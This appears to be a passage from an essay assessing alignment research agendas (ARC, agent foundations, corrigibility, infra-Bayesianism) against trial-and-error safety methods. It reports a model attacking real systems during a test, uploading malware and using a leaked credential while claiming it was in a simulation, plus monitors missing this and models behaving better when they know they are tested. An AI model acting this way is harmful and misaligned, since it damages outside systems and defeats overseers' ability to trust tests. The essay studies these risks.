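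The other models were less orderly. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but not at all when the similarity was higher. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some of the cooperation may therefore be a reaction to the word "similarity" rather than a calculation about the opponent.

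Kundu and colleagues developed a formal theory in which a player expects similar opponents to change strategy along with it. With a similarity of zero, the theory gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. With a similarity of one, the players must choose the strategy that is best for everyone if they all use it. But they built the theory to capture behaviour they had already seen, so its fit to that behaviour doesn't count as a successful prediction.

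Theorists correctly predicted that AI systems would face this problem, but not which answer language models would tend to give. The models were presumably trained on much of the debate, so their answers are poor evidence about which theory is correct.

### Belief states in a small transformer

The clearest successful prediction comes from computational mechanics, a theory of how an ideal observer predicts a sequence. In 2024, Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues applied it to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models.

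They generated sequences in a three-symbol alphabet from a source with three hidden states. An observer who knows the source's rules but can't see its state can only assign a probability to each state. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The observer updates them by Bayes' rule after each new symbol, which moves the point. For this source, the reachable points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

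The researchers calculated the fractal from the source alone. They then trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, without giving it any information about the hidden states. The network represented its input at each step as 64 numbers. The researchers fitted the best linear map from those numbers to the ideal observer's probabilities, and its output closely matched the fractal. The pattern was absent before training and became sharper during training.

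They also tried a source that produces two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two match. Two situations sometimes call for the same prediction about the next bit but different predictions about later bits. The network represented such situations differently, so it had learned more about the source than it needed to predict the next bit.

Here the theory predicted the exact shape, which makes the result much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. It supports the idea that training can push a network towards an ideal form of reasoning without anyone designing it to reason that way. However, nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary language, so nobody can calculate the corresponding shape for a commercial model. The result is also only about prediction, which a system can do well without having any goals.

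### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds will tend to form many of the same concepts, because the world makes those concepts useful.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues found some supporting evidence in 2024, although they were not testing Wentworth's theory. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models, even though the language and vision models had learned from different kinds of data. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by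 noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

Models' values seem to converge as well. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggested that this was because their training data overlapped. Overlapping training data makes convergence weaker evidence for natural abstractions, because models that learn from the same human writing may share human concepts even if those concepts aren't natural to other minds.

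One critic of the hypothesis points out that nobody had a correct formal concept of temperature or pressure in 1600, so people with essentially modern brains had done without these concepts for about 99.8% of our species' roughly 200,000-year history. A defender can reply that Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which two observers' concepts must translate into each other, and doesn't require every mind to discover them. That is true, but it makes the theorem less useful for predicting which concepts a new AI system will have.

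The hypothesis predicted convergence before Huh and colleagues measured it, but not how much there would be. Their experiment also did not check whether the theorem's conditions held. The result is encouraging for the general idea but provides little evidence about the mathematics.

### Can engineers use any of this?

The third claim is the hardest to answer. Even Resolution's founders acknowledge that no existing alignment theory nonprofit has yet affected how companies train their most advanced models. That is true of agent foundations, but also of the kinds of theory that started from neural networks.

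Theoretical research programs vary a lot in how close they are to practical use. ARC's planned estimates would take a trained network as their input, and Timaeus has applied singular learning theory to models with billions of parameters. Debate theorists already have a training procedure in mind, but a proof that honesty wins has little practical use if ordinary training never finds the winning strategy. Learning theory might help by showing which strategies training can reach. Agent foundations is further from practical use, since most of its theorems don't involve training.

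Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of agents that plan for the worst case, shows what a first step can look like. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working program for a learning agent of this kind. A hypothesis in this theory can contain infinitely many probability distributions, so the program stores only the extreme points, much as a list of corners is enough to describe a polygon.

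They tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle closely related to playing against a copy. In their version, a clear box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. If the predictor is right with probability *α*, taking only the opaque box is worth 10*α* and taking both is worth 10(1 − *α*) + 1. Taking one box is therefore better when *α* is above 0.55, and the agent switched at that threshold. But the programmers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

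In a harder test, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one of which gave a reward more often than the other. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also had some chance of taking away 1,000 points. An ordinary Bayesian agent started with an estimate of how likely a risky world was. The infra-Bayesian agent made no such estimate and prepared for whichever kind of world was worse.

| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Its initial estimate of that chance | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
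|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong estimate, but no better than one with a good estimate. When the world was almost certainly safe, its caution led to about 100 times as much regret. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how reliable the initial estimate is.

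People can turn at least one theory from agent foundations into a working program. This program handles a few possible outcomes and a small set of hypotheses, and Aryal and colleagues have not shown how to extend it to large neural networks. Engineers can't yet use the theory, but there is little evidence for the much stronger claim that they never could.

### How well do current methods work?

If companies could align superintelligent AI without theory, it would hardly matter whether the theorems were true. They usually train a model on examples and feedback, test it, and correct the faults they find. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 overview, reports that models have become more aligned by several measures as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

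Alignment results for language models can look very good. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model did better than any earlier one on the company's automated alignment audit. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found attempts to get round restrictions or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of completions. All of these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no signs that the model was trying to evade oversight.

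Less than a week later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had attacked real computer systems during tests. A contractor had built cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet but weren't. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a leaked credential to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

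Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this serious. It had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. One of its newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as a simulation.

The aftermath is evidence both for and against trial and error. Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced the biased reasoning behind the incident. So Anthropic could find and reduce the problem after it had happened, without deep theory. But it called one of the newer models, Mythos 5.1, "a slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour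 in its automated audit.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Tests can give a lot of confidence if they are a fair sample of real use. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, so roughly three million tests without a failure would rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence. AI companies can easily work on that scale. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts when it looked for further incidents.

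But the calculation fails if the model behaves differently during tests, and running more tests would not fix it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Telling the previous version the same thing barely changed its rate, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

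Anthropic has found related signs in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's tools linked an internal recognition of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

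Soares and Fallenstein worried in 2014 that a capable system would have reasons to deceive its operators, and such a system would behave better when observed. There are more innocent explanations for this behaviour, such as that a model may have learned that tasks labelled as tests have stricter rules. Whatever the explanation, the theorists identified a weakness of testing that has become a practical problem, though they haven't supplied a remedy either.

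### Can people keep fixing things as they go?

Resolution's founders call most of the AI companies' methods "essentially reactive". They think these methods work, but that nobody can predict when they will stop working, so the methods are unlikely to justify confidence before someone trains a superintelligence. The founders want to prove that a training method becomes safe as data and training time grow, under assumptions that real networks may not satisfy. They would then change real training to fit those assumptions more closely. They don't think any one of their approaches is very likely to succeed.

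Clark takes a middle position in *Import AI 461*. He considers the current approach of watching for failures and working on them roughly adequate for today's models, but thinks people definitely need better methods before AI systems start building large parts of their successors. Others expect the current approach to keep working if each generation of models helps align the next.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the risk falls quickly enough from one generation of models to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 2% chance of a failure that nobody can recover from. After 20 generations, the total risk is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. If people learn enough from each generation to halve the risk in the next, the total never exceeds about 4%. Steady improvement in alignment scores therefore doesn't settle the disagreement. More capable models can do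 more damage when they fail, so the scores have to improve faster than the potential damage grows.

The people discussing the "slump" also argued about how often theory has come before practice. One held that since the 18th century nearly every major branch of science had grown out of trial and error guided by a narrow understanding. Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained it, and steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics. Another replied that understanding matters most when people have to succeed at the first attempt. Someone who knows about germs will think of boiling the can straight away, and won't have to learn to do it from people falling ill.

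The first nuclear reactors are a better guide than canning or steam engines, because there were some mistakes their builders could not risk making. Before they achieved a self-sustaining reaction, physicists knew that it would depend on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. When *k* is below 1, a reaction dies out unless something keeps supplying neutrons. A steady supply is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. When *k* is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially.

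The physicists could not calculate *k* from first principles, because it depended on details such as traces of impurities in the materials. They had to measure it by building piles of uranium and graphite. But they knew from the theory what to measure and which value was dangerous, so they could tell they were approaching the threshold while the pile was still safe, and they had control rods ready. Alignment researchers can measure many properties of a model, such as how often it cheats and how coherent its preferences are, but nobody has shown which measurement, if any, would give the same kind of warning.

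## What would show that a theoretical agenda is a dead end?

The clearest evidence would be a proof that the agenda's goal is impossible. Such proofs are rare in alignment, because few people have stated a goal precisely enough for anyone to prove it impossible. Most impossibility results so far rule out only one formulation of a goal. Without a proof, observers have to judge an agenda by its record, especially by what its researchers do when an idea fails and whether they meet targets they set in advance.

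### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that one failed prediction should not end a research programme. Every programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters hold on to, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

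The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice kept Newton's theory of gravity by proposing an unseen planet to explain a discrepancy. The two proposals seemed equally reasonable until astronomers searched for the planets. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, so Le Verrier supposed that another planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position in 1846. In 1859 he explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity.

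Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover, and Paul Feyerabend objected that without one, Lakatos's standard gives scientists no advice. Lakatos accepted that a scientist could rationally stay with such a programme if they were honest about its record, but he thought funders could reasonably refuse to pay for it.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it to see where it leads. People in this dispute treat the two as one decision. In the early 17th century, Galileo's physics explained far less than Aristotle's, so there was little reason to accept it as a whole. But Galileo was quickly solving new problems with it, and Laudan thought that was a good reason to pursue it.

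This distinction matters for agent foundations because nobody has a complete theory of agency to accept. Supporters of the agenda only have to show that it is worth pursuing. By Laudan's standard, that depends on how fast it has recently solved problems compared with the alternatives, and the pace varies across the agenda. Researchers have proved theorems about shared concepts quickly since 2025, but progress on corrigibility has been slow for a decade.

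### How can a theory fail if it makes few predictions?

Lakatos's standard is hard to apply to research that makes few predictions about anything observable, which is how Altair describes agent foundations in *Agent foundations*. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks that with AI, people already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms. They don't know which phenomena will follow, such as how many systems will come to seek resources whatever their goals are. He therefore sees no use for more data and finds questions about experiments misplaced.

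Pure mathematics doesn't supply a standard either. A mathematician can choose any consistent axioms, but Altair wants axioms that describe real agents, so a correct proof is not enough for agent foundations to succeed. The field also avoids the usual way for a science to fail, which is to make a false prediction.

Altair points out that cosmologists worked out the origin of the universe in great detail without being able to experiment on it. But they had observations that could have proved them wrong, and a critic who replied to Altair thought theorists of agency could test their theories against people and current AI models in the same way. The critic also warned against taking comfort in famous cases of abstract mathematics proving useful, since nobody tells stories about the far larger amount that never did. Another reader answered that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and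 that pure thought has produced some very valuable ideas. Erwin Schrödinger, for example, predicted that genes are stored in an "aperiodic crystal" before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The critic replied that such ideas became knowledge only after experiments had separated them from the bad ones.

The critic is right that theorists need some check besides elegance. Lakatos had described one in his earlier work on mathematics, using Leonhard Euler's rule that the corners, edges and faces of a solid satisfy *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender of the rule can declare that hollow cubes are not proper solids, which saves the rule but adds no knowledge. Mathematicians eventually did better by finding the hidden condition, which is that the surface must be in one piece and have no tunnels through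 it. If a one-piece surface has *g* tunnels, the total is 2 − 2*g*. A square picture frame, with one tunnel, has 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

The better repair also gave correct answers for shapes that had not prompted it. Theorists can apply the same check to a new definition of agency, trust or corrigibility by asking whether it answers questions it wasn't designed to answer. A definition fails if it only excludes the latest counterexample. Logical induction passes, since ten of its twelve desirable properties followed without anyone building them in.

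### Five kinds of evidence

Some observations would count against a theoretical agenda much more heavily than others. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. A proof that the goal is impossible. This is conclusive if the proof's assumptions cover every version of the goal that would be good enough.
2. The failure of a premise that every route to the goal needs. This is almost as strong, but someone may later find a route that nobody had thought of.
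3. Repeated repairs that solve only problems the agenda created for itself. This is what a degenerating programme looks like from the inside, although a programme on its way to a breakthrough can look similar for years.
4. Missed milestones that the researchers set in advance. These show at least that the researchers misjudged the difficulty.
5. A rival approach that solves the same problem. This makes the agenda unnecessary, but the agenda might still have reached its goal, so it is poor evidence of a dead end in the strict sense.

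The value of a milestone depends on how much more likely a sound agenda is to reach it than a dead end. Suppose a sound agenda has a 70% chance of meeting a target within two years and a dead end has a 20% chance. An observer who starts with even odds should put the probability of a dead end at 73% if the researchers miss the target (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3)) and 22% if they meet it (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7)). A target that both kinds of agenda would probably miss, such as a finished theory of agency by next year, is almost useless as a test.

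### What Gödel did to Hilbert's programme

The best-known case of a proof ending a theoretical programme comes from mathematics. In the early 1920s David Hilbert wanted to put all of mathematics beyond doubt. Some colleagues distrusted reasoning about infinite sets, which had led to contradictions. Hilbert proposed to write mathematics as a formal system of axioms and rules, then to prove that they could never produce a contradiction. The proof would use only "finitary" methods, simple reasoning about finite strings of symbols that even the sceptics accepted. He also hoped the system would settle every mathematical question and that a mechanical procedure would find the answers.

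In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided, so no single system could settle every question. His second theorem, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, did more damage to Hilbert's program. If the system includes all finitary reasoning, then finitary reasoning cannot prove the system consistent either, because the system can already prove anything that finitary reasoning can.

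The word "if" matters because, as Gödel himself noted in 1931, there might be finitary proofs that the system could not express. Few logicians now expect that possibility to save Hilbert's original plan, but it shows how much an impossibility result depends on matching an informal goal to a formal statement.

A good deal of Hilbert's program survived. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent using finitary methods plus one stronger principle, a form of induction along an infinite ordering longer than the whole numbers. Some smaller systems do have all the properties Hilbert wanted. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of addition alone is complete and that a mechanical procedure can decide every statement in it, and Alfred Tarski later proved the same for elementary geometry. Logicians have also shown that large parts of ordinary mathematics rest on assumptions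 Hilbert would probably have accepted. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had to define computation exactly to prove that the general decision procedure Hilbert wanted could not exist, and their definitions gave computer science its foundations.

Hilbert's programme was a dead end as he stated it, but it was also one of the most productive in the history of logic. Gödel could refute it because Hilbert had stated his goal so clearly. Agent foundations has no equally clear statement of its overall goal, so no theorem could refute the whole agenda, but that is not a point in its favour.

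### Do impossibility results rule out corrigibility?

Corrigibility, an agent's willingness to be corrected or switched off, is the part of agent foundations where impossibility results bear most directly on the goal. Three pieces of work show how much these results rule out.

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong studied a simple case in *Corrigibility* (2015), an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its normal task if nobody presses the button, and gets 1 point for shutting down if somebody does. It will try to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20 points instead, it will try to get the button pressed. Armstrong's proposed remedy, utility indifference, adds a correction that makes the two cases equal:

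correction = expected score if nobody presses − expected score for shutting down if somebody does

In the first example the correction is 9 points, so the agent expects 10 either way and has no reason to interfere.

But the agent also has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire is coming loose and fixing it would lower the agent's score by a hundredth of a point, the agent will leave it, because it expects 10 points whether or not the button works. For the same reason, it might build helpers that ignore the button. Soares and colleagues examined several such proposals and found that none met all their requirements, but they did not prove that every formula fails.

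The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), proving three theorems about whole classes of agents. They show that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the button being pressed, even when that means giving up something else they value. One source of the trouble is complete preferences, which means that given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Suppose such an agent values shutting down now exactly as much as making 10 widgets. It prefers 11 widgets to 10, so it must also prefer 11 widgets to shutting down, and it will resist the button whenever it expects to make 11. Almost any other change to the outcomes would also end the exact indifference. Thornley also proved that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later. Designers can't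 simply remove patience, because it is part of what makes an agent useful.

Thornley used the theorems to decide which condition to drop, and chose completeness. He proposed agents that prefer one outcome to another only if they shut down at the same time in both. Such an agent prefers 11 widgets to 10 over the same working life, but has no preference between a short life and a long one, even if one of them yields an extra widget. Thornley and several colleagues then used a new reward function to train small agents in simple grid worlds, where the agents learned to work effectively without favouring longer or shorter runs. Nobody knows whether this would hold in a far more capable system. Still, the theorems ruled out one large class of designs and led to a new one that researchers could test, which is what Lakatos would call a progressive repair.

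In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed CAST, or "corrigibility as singular target", which would give an AI no goal except corrigibility. Harms also offered a tentative formal measure of corrigibility. Roughly, it rewards an AI when the people in charge get better results by acting on their real values than they would by acting on other values. Maximising this measure is dangerous because an AI can widen the gap by worsening the results people would get by acting on those other values. In *Serious Flaws in CAST* (2025), Harms reported serious problems with the measure. Harms also criticised the earlier picture of corrigibility as a basin, in which an almost corrigible AI would help its designers make it fully corrigible. Harms still favoured corrigibility as a target. The flaws therefore count against one formula and one reason for optimism, but they don't show that the target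 is unachievable.

A theorem proving the whole goal impossible would have to cover agents with incomplete preferences, agents that are unsure of their own goals, and systems that don't maximise anything. No one has proved such a theorem. Ten years of failed formulas are still evidence that the problem is hard, and each new proposal that fails for an old reason adds to that evidence.

### ARC's bet

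ARC's research is a better test case than agent foundations because Christiano, who leads ARC, has said how likely it is to work and when failure might become clear. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also says that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, a period that runs into 2027.

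He doesn't think theory is the only hope, since he gives existing methods only a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, people would need a new approach and would probably have months or years to find it, rather than decades, while also dealing with emergencies. Their AI assistants might still produce conceptual research that looks better than it is. He therefore wants to do some of the thinking in advance. He thinks waiting would teach researchers little, because a model that would try to seize power need not differ in any interesting way from one that already hacks a website to get a reward. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

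Christiano also says that one of the main arguments against working at ARC is that existing methods may be good enough in principle, but people could still lose control by applying them badly. In that case, careful engineering would help more than a new theory. One critic disagreed, arguing that most alignment work at AI companies amounts to adding training exercises that reward good behaviour, and that none of it has much chance of working on superintelligent systems. If the critic is right, backup plans like ARC's are worth more than Christiano claims.

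The plan rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. If billiard balls in a simulation gather on one side of the table, for example, someone can eventually work out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a version of this the "no coincidence principle", and Christiano thinks it is very likely to hold for neural networks. The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the thing it explains. ARC hopes that while one search trains a network, a similar search can find the reasons for the network's behaviour. Christiano thinks this bet is more likely to fail than succeed.

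### Competing with sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned these bets into a measurable target. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions are all true. If the conditions are independent and each is true one time in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup>. Seeing it by running the model on random inputs would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but someone who understood the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs and multiply them.

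ARC conjectures that for every type of network, there is a method that takes the network's parameters and a reasonably short explanation of its structure, and estimates its average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The method must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a program has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs, and an initial analysis suggests an average output of 0, then seeing an output of 1 on a hundred inputs should raise the estimate only to 100 ÷ 2<sup>*n*</sup>, whereas sampling would give an estimate of 1. This rule, though counterintuitive, makes sense because a deceptive model may behave well on exactly the inputs that people test.

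The first version of ARC's conjecture had a loophole, because the "explanation" could state the answer. ARC now requires one explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the same network. This change made the conjecture harder to satisfy, so it did not make it harder to refute. But "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so what would refute the principle remains partly open to dispute.

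A plausible impossibility result already limits how ARC can proceed. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its behaviour. If someone could scramble a network's parameters in this way, nobody could explain the network by studying it only after training. Winer gives this as a reason for ARC's plan to follow the training process, an approach the result would not rule out.

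### What a former researcher found missing

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of its larger plans, and later published the obstacles he saw. The one he feared most concerns facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, for reasons that lie in American history. A method for finding explanations has to treat such facts as given. But if it can also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it will miss the deception it is supposed to find.

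Matolcsi also worried that the search for explanations could waste effort. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the facts about deception. Some behaviour also depends on things outside the model. To explain why an AI succeeds at a task, we may have to explain why a piece of software works, or why the people the AI hired did their jobs.

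Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It used to let some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, go unexplained. Now it aims to explain everything that happens inside a closed computation. For example, ARC should be able to predict how much losing the queen hurts a chess program's chances, and its prediction should be more accurate than an estimate from playing out a set of games. Only facts about outside data may remain unexplained, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's success. The claim that "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it.

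Christiano calls the new answers bolder and more falsifiable, which seems fair. If ARC fails to explain a chess program, it can no longer say that the leftover facts never needed explaining. But he has mostly moved the difficulty to an earlier stage, where ARC has yet to succeed, and his answer about outside data is still a plan. Another critic doubts that any explanation of a model's computation could be enough, because whether an action is aligned depends on people's intentions and the situation. ARC's plan includes a separate standard for judging outcomes, but Winer considers this its most neglected part.

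### Has ARC beaten sampling?

ARC has beaten sampling on random networks that are wide and fairly shallow. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output, over random inputs, of multilayer perceptrons with random weights. These are simple networks in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a fixed function.

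The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a summary of how the network's values are distributed, without running any input through the network. The summary is a series of statistics called cumulants, which begins with averages and covariances. Later cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, and the method drops those above some order *K*.

For a network with *n* units per layer, one run takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, so a sampler needs about *n*<sup>2</sup> ÷ *ε*<sup>2</sup> steps to reduce the average squared error to *ε*<sup>2</sup>. Wu and colleagues proved that their method needs only about *n* ÷ *ε*<sup>2</sup> steps, as long as the number of layers is fixed, the required error is small enough and the function between layers is a polynomial. They also ran experiments with 256 units per layer and a more common function between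 layers. With two hidden layers, their method's error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's, and with four it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most elaborate version of their method did worse than sampling.

The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events well, and these events matter most for safety. Using as much compute as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%. At such low probabilities, sampling with that much compute is less accurate than guessing zero.

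*Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) work, describes how the team first tried its methods on small language models, then moved to simpler random networks, which had learned nothing and so had no structure to explain. A critic could call this a retreat, but ARC argues that a trained network contains the same randomness as an untrained one, with structure added, so researchers need to understand the randomness first. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that even this first step is incomplete, because the methods break down as networks get deeper.

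The challenge was a public contest, open to any technique, to improve on ARC's methods. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. A contestant who blogs as jamesrahenry writes that one team tested how much the standard formulas could improve by replacing every approximation in them with the true value. Even then, the formulas would have finished only about fifth.

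This result counts against ARC's current formulas, and a little against the hope that better ones are easy to find. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because methods that satisfy it could exist even if contestants didn't find them in one summer. For Phase 2 the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units, explicitly to make ARC's style of method more competitive. That looks like changing the test after an unfavourable result, although ARC had announced beforehand that the dimensions might change.

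The change also makes Phase 2 a more demanding test of ARC's expectations. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error grows with depth divided by width, raised to the power *K*. That ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and is 1/64 in Phase 2, the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC's method had clearly won. jamesrahenry's measurements also showed formulas keeping their advantage over sampling beyond 48 layers at this width. Entries were due by 17 October 2026. If sampling still produced the best ones, ARC would find it harder to blame the depth of the networks.

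Results on trained networks will matter more than either phase. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about structured networks. He writes that understanding simple examples would be a big win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

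Christiano's forecast can be used to estimate how much we could learn in the coming year. Suppose ARC has a 10% chance of success and, if it is going to fail, an even chance that this becomes clear within a year. If the year passes without clear signs of failure, the chance of success should rise to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. That is still low, but it is nearly double the original chance, which would strengthen the case for continuing.

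### The tests applied to agent foundations

ARC's agenda is related to agent foundations but distinct from it, so ARC's results can't settle whether the older agenda is a dead end. The same five tests are less conclusive when applied to agent foundations, partly because MIRI and its successors set fewer targets.

| Test | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the goal is impossible | Löb's theorem blocks one kind of trust in successors. Thornley's theorems block one class of corrigible agents. | Several formulations closed, but not the goal |
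| Failure of a premise that every route needs | Companies built powerful AI without a theory of intelligence, but theorists can still try to explain the result. Nobody has shown that agency has no general mathematical description. | Not failed |
| Repairs that solve only self-made problems | Much work on successor trust repairs a difficulty that arises for agents that rely on formal proof. Logical induction and the theorems on shared concepts answer broader questions. | A warning sign for successor trust and corrigibility, but not for the whole agenda |
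| Missed milestones | MIRI judged progress too slow, but it published few dated targets that outsiders could check. | Mostly impossible to score |
| A rival that solves the problem | Training and testing have improved the behaviour of current models, but have not shown that a superintelligent system would be safe. | Not yet |

None of these verdicts shows a dead end, but they don't show a healthy agenda either, since a programme can pass the first two tests by being vague. The milestones entry is the most damaging to the agenda's defenders, because they could have done something about it. The repairs entry depends on judgement. The work on Löb's theorem will look essential to someone who expects real AI systems to rely on proofs about themselves, but otherwise it will look like a problem that logicians created for themselves.

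### What would count as success?

These tests can count against critics as well as defenders, but only if both sides agree beforehand on what results would change their minds. A finished theory of agency is too distant to be a useful target, and another elegant theorem is too easy to produce.

For corrigibility, a reasonable target is a definition that meets the original requirements of Soares and colleagues, including that an agent keep its shutdown button working and build it into any successor. The definition should apply to agents with limited computing power and survive a few years of determined attempts to find a counterexample. Defenders of the agenda would be wrong if someone proved that no useful agent, even one with incomplete preferences, can meet the requirements.

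Researchers could test the theory of natural latents by choosing some trained networks, predicting which of their internal variables must correspond, and publishing the prediction before looking. The experiment on belief states in a small transformer worked this way. A failed prediction would mean that the networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, not that the theorem is false. If predictions kept failing, the theorem would be of little use for alignment.

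The advice Demski hopes to give engineers can be tested once it differs from what they would do anyway. Two teams could train similar models, with only one team following the advice, and a third team that didn't know which model was which could look for the failures the theory predicts.

ARC's next milestone is easier to state. ARC should beat sampling on a small trained network, using an explanation found during training with no more compute than the training itself. A more ambitious test would be to predict how often a model fails in a rare situation before anyone has seen it fail, then run the model enough times to measure the true rate. If ARC can't pass the first test even on two-layer networks, its second bet will look much worse than it does now. If it succeeds, critics will have to explain why the method should stop working on larger networks.
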